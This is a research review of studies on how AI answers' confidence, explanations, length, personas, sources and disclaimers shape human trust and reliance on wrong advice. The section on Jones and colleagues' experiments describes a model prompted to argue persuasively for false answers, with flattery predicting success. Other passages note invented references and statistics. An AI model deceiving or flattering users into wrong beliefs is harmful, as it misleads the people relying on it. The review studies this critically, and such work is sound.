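A hedge is useful when it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to readers. They compared two estimates of the chance that an answer was right, one calculated from the model's internal probabilities and one given by a person who had read only the model's explanation.

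The calibration gap is their term for the difference in how well these two estimates match accuracy. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference in how well the model and the person distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might assign 90% to most of its right answers and 50% to most of its wrong ones, while its readers believe 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The readers would then have lost nearly all the information in the model's probabilities.

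The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini for short trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

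The model then wrote an explanation in response to a separate prompt that included the answer it had chosen. This order matters because a model asked to explain an answer tends to write an argument for it, however close the choice was. In one of the paper's made-up examples, a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 46%, and a reader thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default style. They tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and the results showed both a calibration gap and a discrimination gap.

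The choice of questions contributed to the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the range of model confidence roughly evenly, so the set included many more uncertain answers than a random selection would. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Participants who expected a model to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy even if its wording had not influenced them. The selection can't as easily explain the discrimination gap, because recognising which answers are right doesn't depend on knowing how many are.

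### Three levels of certainty and three lengths

In the second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations by prompting the models to write with low, medium or high confidence and at three lengths. Each of the nine kinds of explanation began with its expression of certainty. People's estimates changed with the wording, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

Participants' estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the length could hardly have affected accuracy. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and non-experts do little better than chance on MMLU questions, so they had little except the explanation to go by. According to the persuasion theories, people in this position are influenced more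 by the number of arguments than by their quality.

An expert persona may be more likely to increase trust by making answers longer than by adding boosters such as "certainly". *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found longer answers under expert roles, but the evidence on how certain those answers sound is weak and mixed. A model that answers as an economist could therefore seem more credible simply because it writes two more paragraphs. Nobody has tested this directly, but a study would only need to compare a persona's full answers with the same answers shortened to the length of those written without a persona.

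Steyvers and colleagues also used the second experiment to test wording that matched the model's confidence, so that answers with lower model confidence were worded less confidently. Both gaps shrank, so people used the information in the wording, as they did with the well-placed hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) included a condition that the experiment on length lacked, in which the model gives no explanation. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Explanations, links to sources and contradictions in the answers affected how far the participants relied on them. One participant said that more explanation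 would make it easier to rely on an answer.

In the main experiment, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw all the combinations.

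| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Clickable sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Explanations therefore made people more willing to follow an answer whether or not it was right. Readers can catch a wrong answer by finding the fault in its explanation, but this takes effort and often knowledge of the subject. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so answers that look well supported may discourage the questions that would reveal a mistake.

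Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make a model look like an expert, and Kim and colleagues considered it possible that people would take sources as a mark of credibility without checking them. The result for wrong answers suggests that at least some people did use the sources to check. This result applies to links that people can open. A bare reference to "a 2019 review" might well work more like a professional title, adding credibility without helping people check the answer, and models sometimes invent references.

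People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally in the models' text, so the three explanations may also have been weaker in other ways. If models write more coherent explanations for their wrong answers, people will lose one of the clues they use to reject those answers.

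### Authoritative style in a conversation about money

Researchers have studied how authoritative style as a whole, not just stated confidence, persuades people. For example, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied the persuasive power of authoritative style and of disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*.

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether an authoritative style changes people's decisions. In the study, 360 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. They then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

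The chatbot had eight versions, each authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional. The authoritative versions were prompted to use declarative statements, "we" in place of "I", and few hedges such as "perhaps". The submissive versions were prompted to be apologetic and hesitant, ask questions and use "I" often.

The authoritative style had no significant effect on donations, with an estimate close to zero. It didn't affect ratings of trust or competence either. Participants rated the submissive chatbots slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

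The chatbots in Genç and colleagues' study may not have sounded authoritative enough to test whether that style works. The researchers generated 800 sample messages and analysed them with a word-counting program. The submissive messages used "I" and "me" more often than the authoritative ones, but the two did not differ significantly in words that express certainty. A separate group of 193 people correctly identified optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time.

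Based on the figures for the eight versions, people recognised about 77% of the authoritative chatbots but only about 42% of the submissive ones. For submissive chatbots that were also optimistic, the figure was below 25%. Genç and colleagues suggest that an optimistic tone sounds confident in itself. GPT-4o may also be hard to make hesitant, in which case the experiment compared authoritative chatbots with chatbots that often sounded authoritative too.

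The failed instruction matters to anyone who writes persona prompts, because a company can tell its model to sound authoritative or humble and get text that users barely tell apart. Similarly, the "bold" and "cautious" physician personas tested by Abdullahi and colleagues did not reliably behave as described.

The rational style had a clearer effect. These chatbots used more numbers, and people rated them 0.36 points more competent, but the style did not significantly change donations. The prompts had told all eight versions to make up realistic data or stories, so at least some of the numbers may have been invented. Ji and colleagues found unsupported statistics in some answers written under a persona, and the higher ratings here suggest that such statistics can make a model look more competent.

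Perceptions and decisions also diverged in the comparison between optimistic and pessimistic chatbots. People trusted the pessimistic ones less and thought them less competent, but tended to donate more money to them, although that difference was small and only marginally significant. A donation also depends on how much someone cares about wildlife, which a confident tone can't settle. An authoritative style may have more influence when people are judging whether a claim is true.

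A smaller test of authority cues found a difference in the same direction. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants gave paragraphs with cues of urgency, authority and social proof an average trust rating of 3.90, compared with 3.97 for paragraphs without them. The paper suggests that its highly educated participants may have recognised the cues as promotional language. Because the test combined the three kinds of cue, it can't show the effect of authority alone.

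### Fifteen medical vignettes

The most direct challenge to the confidence heuristic is Denecke and Gabarron's survey of 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. An AI tool wrote the exchanges to be confident or tentative, accurate or inaccurate, and with or without a disclaimer. After each exchange, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice.

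The paper reports the ratings for each exchange separately. Averaging them by type gives:

| Type of advice | Exchanges | Chatbot sounds confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident tone | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative tone | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident tone | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative tone | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The intended tone barely changed how confident the chatbot sounded, while accuracy changed it by more than a point. In the paper's statistical model, inaccurate advice also received about two points less trust than accurate advice. People may have judged the advice first and then described good advice as confident, which reverses the usual account that they infer competence from confidence. If so, ratings of perceived confidence partly measure approval, and a correlation between perceived confidence and trust is poor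 evidence that one causes the other.

People did not always spot bad advice. The share who agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache. Many others were neutral, including 31% for the inaccurate advice about chest pain. No clinician checked the answers, so the accuracy labels rest on the researchers' judgement.

### What limits the vignette result

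Denecke and Gabarron describe their study as exploratory, and its design leaves the effect of tone uncertain. The three features make eight possible combinations, but each health problem came in only three versions. The confident inaccurate answers were all about the rash, heartburn and fever, while the two tentative ones were about chest pain and the headache. Any difference between the tones in inaccurate advice could therefore be due to the health problems instead.

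The comparison is slightly fairer for accurate advice, because each problem had one accurate answer in each tone. The tentative version sounded more confident for the rash (5.7 against 4.8) and less confident for the child's fever (4.9 against 5.8). These two differences cancel out in the table's near-identical averages. The other three differences were smaller. For both the rash and the fever, only the version that sounded more confident had a disclaimer, so tone wasn't the only thing that changed.

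The order was the same for everyone, so learning and tiredness are hard to rule out. For each illness, the inaccurate answer was numbered second of three, so participants who read the answers in that order had just seen accurate advice about the same symptoms. One accurate answer about chest pain said that it could be a heart attack and told the user to call the emergency services. Milder advice on the next page would have looked suspicious by comparison, but a patient who gets only one answer can't make that comparison.

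The researchers also didn't check whether the two tones differed. One "tentative" answer about the headache read, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." Apart from the "probably", this advice is fairly assured, so it isn't surprising that people heard it that way. The researchers didn't test the two tones against each other either. Their tests on tone compare how confident each chatbot sounded with how willing people were to follow it, and their statistical model of trust includes accuracy but not tone.

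In written comments, participants said that words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence in the advice, which conflicts with the ratings. This is weak evidence because a small language model summarized the comments and no person checked the summary, but it agrees with the experiments on hedges.

The vignette results suggest that content can outweigh tone when people are able to judge the content. Most adults have some idea of what to do about chest pain or a feverish child. Many fewer can tell whether an answer to a professional-level MMLU question is right, and on those questions wording and length changed what people believed. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the persuasion theories would predict it.

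Confident wording may also make a mistake easier to spot. The two inaccurate answers that people most often took for accurate were both tentative, at 27% and 36%, while the three confident ones ranged from 11% to 22%. The confident answer about heartburn told the user to ignore it because "heartburn is never dangerous", and the word "never" alone would make many people doubt that. A hedge can make a wrong answer sound more reasonable as well as less certain, and "probably just eye strain" is easier to believe. The illnesses also differed, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

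## Experiments that test whether users follow wrong advice

The claim that people follow AI advice "regardless of correctness" has a strong sense and a weak one. In the strong sense, people are just as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice:

$$P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong}) = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right})$$

The claim that users follow wrong advice is true in a weak sense if they follow any of it, and in a strong sense only if they follow it as often as right advice. If people follow 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, only the weak claim is true. The weak claim holds for almost any adviser whose advice people can't check. Denecke and Gabarron's survey, in which some participants mistook inaccurate medical answers for accurate ones, supports only the weak claim.

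### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a model argued for answers the researchers had chosen. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

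Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and its prompt told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

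| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Switched in the fifth conversation: adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, model adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Even so, 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. But each student had been very unsure about the last question they discussed, so many would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence $c$ would switch by chance with probability $(1-c)/2$. Average confidence was 21%, so by this estimate about 40% would have switched by chance.

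In Experiment 2, 128 other students did the same task without feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. Their confidence shifted by an average of 43 to 46 points whatever the adviser's record, on a scale where going from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other counts as 100 points. With feedback, the average shift had ranged from 48 points for the always-right adviser to 19 for the always-wrong one.

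Experiment 3 was a harder test of persuasion because its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 21% gave up the right answer after advice from the always-wrong adviser, which was not significantly more than the 3% expected by chance. Without feedback, 48% gave it up.

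Trust fell with repeated errors only when people received feedback. In Experiment 1, which gave feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, which gave none, there was no such decline. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% after it had given four right answers, which was not a significant rise. A fairer but exploratory comparison, which adjusted for how often the model argued for the correct answer, suggested a rise from 74% to 90%.

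The adviser's errors affected students' opinions of it more than their decisions to follow it. The students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although most of them had just taken its advice. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, students noticed that the always-wrong adviser made more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

### The adviser's record and the truth of its answer

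The 48% and 38% from Experiment 3 are both rates of following wrong advice, because the last piece of advice was wrong for everyone. The groups differed only in the adviser's earlier record. With about 50 people in each group, the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. The result supports the weak sense of "regardless of correctness" and shows that people learned little from the adviser's record when nobody told them the answers.

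The other three experiments test the strong sense, because the adviser's last answer was right for about half the participants. In Experiment 1, students accepted 76% of the adviser's right answers and 82% of its wrong ones. This difference was not significant, and Experiment 2 also found no significant difference. These experiments had about 120 students each, so they could have missed a modest tendency to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

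People distinguish right advice from wrong advice better when they are more confident in their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the model's answer did not depend on its record. People accepted 81% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones. The estimated difference was only about 1 point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. This is a concern because people mostly ask a model about things they are unsure of.

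Participants who had studied more physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right, but they were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Human advisers and model advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers were ordinary members of an online panel who had to defend an answer they often thought was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would compare with a physicist.

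Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. When the two disagreed in the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of people and the human adviser 50%.

Participants also rated their adviser from 1 to 7 at the end:

| Average rating | Human, half right | Model, half right | Human, always right | Model, always right |
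|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Reliable (would follow its advice in a real situation) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Often incorrect | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Told to argue for a wrong answer | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the first four conversations, the adviser was either right half the time or always right. When the adviser had been right half the time, people found the model clearly more persuasive than the human but hardly more reliable, and they noticed its mistakes as often as the human's. People may be able to recognise a good argument without fully trusting whoever makes it. A perfect record raised the model's reliability rating by 1.4 points and the human's by only 0.5.

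Both the human advisers and the model were more persuasive when they were right. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, which contradicts the strong sense. The model persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .06). This suggests that being right made less difference for the model, but the gaps for humans and the model did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that people are worse at detecting a model's errors than a human's.

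### Whether expert style did the persuading

The model advisers often sounded like experts, but Jones and colleagues did not vary how expert they sounded. In Experiment 4, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Its success could have come from the impression of expertise this gave or from the arguments themselves.

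Experiment 3 provides some evidence that a confident assertion alone is less persuasive than a conversation. Half the students saw only a message stating that a particular option was correct, with no hedge or reason. In the final round, this message persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. In the earlier rounds without feedback, conversations also helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. Students accepted 81% of the model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones after a conversation, but 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones after the bare message. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The results differ perhaps because a student in a conversation can ask questions.

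Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Appeals to experts, research or institutions appeared in only about 6% of conversations. When a model adviser disagreed with a participant, its odds of success were roughly half as high if it made such an appeal, but this association disappeared after adjusting for its other tactics. The models made these appeals more often when participants disagreed with them, so the appeals may be a sign of resistance rather than a cause of failure. Flattery was the best predictor of success. Advisers that complimented the participant in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it might not have caused the success.

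These results suggest that an authoritative tone is unlikely to be the main cause of the reliance, at least on questions like these. However, the model was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant that gives wrong advice by mistake.

### Medical answers from GPT-3 and from doctors

The best-known evidence that people trust inaccurate medical answers comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The journal NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers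 then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined being the patient.

| Average rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
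| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. This supports the weak sense, at least for what people say they would do. The evidence for the strong sense is less clear. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly across the three kinds of answer, but the high-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the low-accuracy ones on validity, trust, completeness and willingness to follow. These differences may be real, and the sample of 96 people may have been too small to show that they are.

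The participants in the study were not asking about their own health, and they trusted only the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors'. Kopka and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the study as showing that patients often trust AI recommendations more than clinicians', even when the AI is demonstrably wrong.

"Low accuracy" is also a broader category than "wrong". An answer that one physician marked "yes" and three marked "maybe" counted as low-accuracy, although nobody had called it inaccurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while those who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests.

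The doctors' answers also set a low standard. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors wrote them voluntarily for an online forum, probably without trying to be thorough. One answer, about taping a football player's fingers, contains several typos. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, even though the three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length or a standard readability score.

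In a separate experiment, each of 100 people saw all the answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The labels generally had little effect. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor, but the label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones (p = .49). If people deferred to a doctor's title without judging the content, the title should have raised trust in the low-accuracy answers too. However, only about a third of the participants saw each label, so the experiment could have missed an effect. The label named a human doctor, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that calling an AI a nurse added nothing.

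Shekar and colleagues did not vary the style of the answers. Their examples suggest that GPT-3's answers were often more cautious than the doctors'. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor's reply began with "No", while GPT-3's said the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. Clear, tidy prose seems a more likely reason for the AI's high ratings than a confident tone, although nobody tested either explanation.

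### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In the experiments so far, people had to pick or rate an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a small AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

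When no money was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with the AI declined 1% to 6%. People with the AI also got fewer answers right, about 9% compared with 28% for people without it, so the AI must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Average confidence rose from 30% without the AI to 76% with it. People who wrote "I don't know" also rated their confidence, which could explain a small part of the rise. Even if all of them had reported zero, the average for the other answers without the AI would have been only about 36%.

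In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without money at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 7% right. Wrong advice can therefore influence people who didn't ask for it, such as those shown AI summaries in search engines.

All the experiments support only the weak sense, because they included almost no correct advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual chatbot is right most of the time could reasonably expect this one to be right about the colour of a turtle. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

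Expert style probably had little to do with these results. The prompt in the first experiment told the model to answer briefly, and the later experiments reused those answers. The AI had no expert title, and participants never saw its name. Short answers still persuaded people here, whereas Jones and colleagues' bare statements persuaded few, probably because their students had to abandon an answer they were almost certain of, while many people here had no idea about the films.

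### Cognitive surrender and the effects of money and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden prompts determined whether it gave right or wrong answers.

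In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Across the three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

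This is strong evidence for the weak sense. The changes in accuracy alone can't show whether the strong sense holds, because right advice can help only people who would have been wrong, and wrong advice can harm only people who would have been right. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may skip their own reasoning when an AI's answer is fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative, but they varied whether the answers were right, not how authoritative they sounded. People who trusted AI more or enjoyed effortful thinking less were more likely to surrender.

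The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would help participants reject faulty advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. The improvement could come from the money, the feedback or both.

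Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of financial incentives alone. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the AI was available, the incentives raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. Participants with incentives asked for the AI's advice slightly less often, but still did so on most questions.

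The cost of the bad advice can be estimated from the payment rule, under which answering pays on average only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that reminded people of the rule before every question, those with the AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without the AI declined 41% and got 27% right, for an average loss of about 3 cents. Stakes larger than ten cents might make people more careful.

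Jones and colleagues tested feedback without financial incentives, and its effect depended on the adviser's record. In Experiment 3, when the adviser was always wrong, feedback reduced the share of students who accepted a wrong answer from 48% to 21%. But when the adviser had previously always been right, feedback raised that share from 38% to 67%. Feedback taught the students how reliable the adviser had been, which did not help them recognise its first mistake. Users who learn from feedback that a model is usually right may likewise become more willing to accept its occasional errors, even if they are better off overall.

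## Deployed assistants and their users: transcripts, audits and surveys

Non-experimental evidence comes from saved conversations, tests of commercial models' answers, surveys and a few documented cases of harm. Saved conversations record users' replies but not what they did with the advice. The tests cover only the models' answers, and the surveys rely on self-reports.

### How often users question an answer

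Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from about 98,000 English-language conversations. Some of the conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had made public. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations with researchers.

A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups. It counted users as checking the answer if they asked "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging it if they called it wrong or proposed a correction, whether or not they were right. It counted users who carried on without doing either as accepting the answer. Biswas and Lin left the fourth group, messages that didn't respond to a checkable claim, out of their rates.

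Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 messages (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). These figures are approximate. A human coder who reviewed samples of the model's labels agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

The other 71% is not a measure of trust, because someone who looks up a drug dose elsewhere before typing the next question counts as accepting the answer. The study also excludes answers that got no reply, so it misses both people who left to act on the advice and people who gave up on the chatbot. The transcripts don't record users' private beliefs or later decisions.

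Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. That fits the idea that people challenge a model when they can see it fail, as programmers often can.

### Confident wording and appeals to authority

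Biswas and Lin also tested which features of an answer were associated with users checking or challenging it, after adjusting for topic, model, length and position in the conversation. In the table, a ratio above 1 means checking or challenging was more likely, relative to accepting, when the answer had that feature. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
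|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10* | 1.04* |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08* |
| Appeal to research, experts or reports | 1.18* | 1.07* |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23* | 1.24* |
| Disclaimer | 1.47* | 1.67* |
| Refusal | 1.83* | 2.09* |

Users checked confidently worded answers about as often as other answers and challenged them slightly more often. If confident wording made people accept answers without question, both ratios in the row for confident wording should be clearly below 1. This is only weak evidence against the suspected link between confident tone and reliance, because the wording wasn't randomly assigned. Models may sound most confident on subjects that users already know well, and disclaimers may tend to come with unhelpful answers that users would have disputed anyway.

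The wording of an answer was also a poor predictor of what users did next. Predictions based on the answer's features scored 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.592.

The answers often appealed to authority without giving users a source to check. About 31.9% invoked research, experts or reports, while 1.33% contained a web address. A small human check suggested that only two-thirds of the flagged appeals were genuine, which would lower their share to about 21%. The saved records may also omit links that users saw. Even so, ordinary chatbot answers seem to contain much of what Ibrahim and colleagues call expert mimicry.

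Biswas and Lin did not compare conversations with and without an expert persona or label, and no published field study appears to have isolated the effect of either. Ji and colleagues found real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, so researchers could compare how users respond with and without one. But people who ask for a cardiologist probably have different questions, and perhaps more faith in the model, than people who don't. A company could avoid this problem by showing the title "AI nurse" to a random half of its customers while keeping the model the same. It could then record how often each group asked for a source or booked the appointment the chatbot recommended.

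### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is roughly the opposite of an expert persona, and by early 2025 the newest commercial models seldom volunteered one. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 models 500 medical questions three times each in early 2025. The questions came from patients' common online searches. npj Digital Medicine published the study as *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*.

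| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The decline was less steady than the yearly averages suggest. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 figure. If the nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most developers' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers a year earlier than the table implies. The starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

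Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure can't be the average of that year's four models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The average with Gemini included is about 10%. Models that read images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64 across all models). Some of the decline may therefore have accompanied a real improvement in accuracy, though Sharma and colleagues point out that even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice.

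### Advice to see a doctor

In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, excluding phrases like "I suggest you consult your physician". Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale and recorded only the highest point each answer reached. An answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted as a referral, so their results don't show how many answers contained a disclaimer. Their patients also described symptoms that no doctor had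 yet seen, which invite a referral more than a general question about a drug does.

The two results are compatible with what the companies say they want, because a model can refer people to a doctor without saying that it isn't one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for disclaimers that direct users to licensed professionals, and that Anthropic has said something similar about Claude.

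All four models recommended professional care more strongly when symptoms were more urgent. But GPT-4o, Claude and Grok also told most patients with low-urgency symptoms to see a professional, although the human raters thought online advice would be enough at first. When nearly every answer includes this recommendation, patients can learn little from it about whether a particular answer is doubtful.

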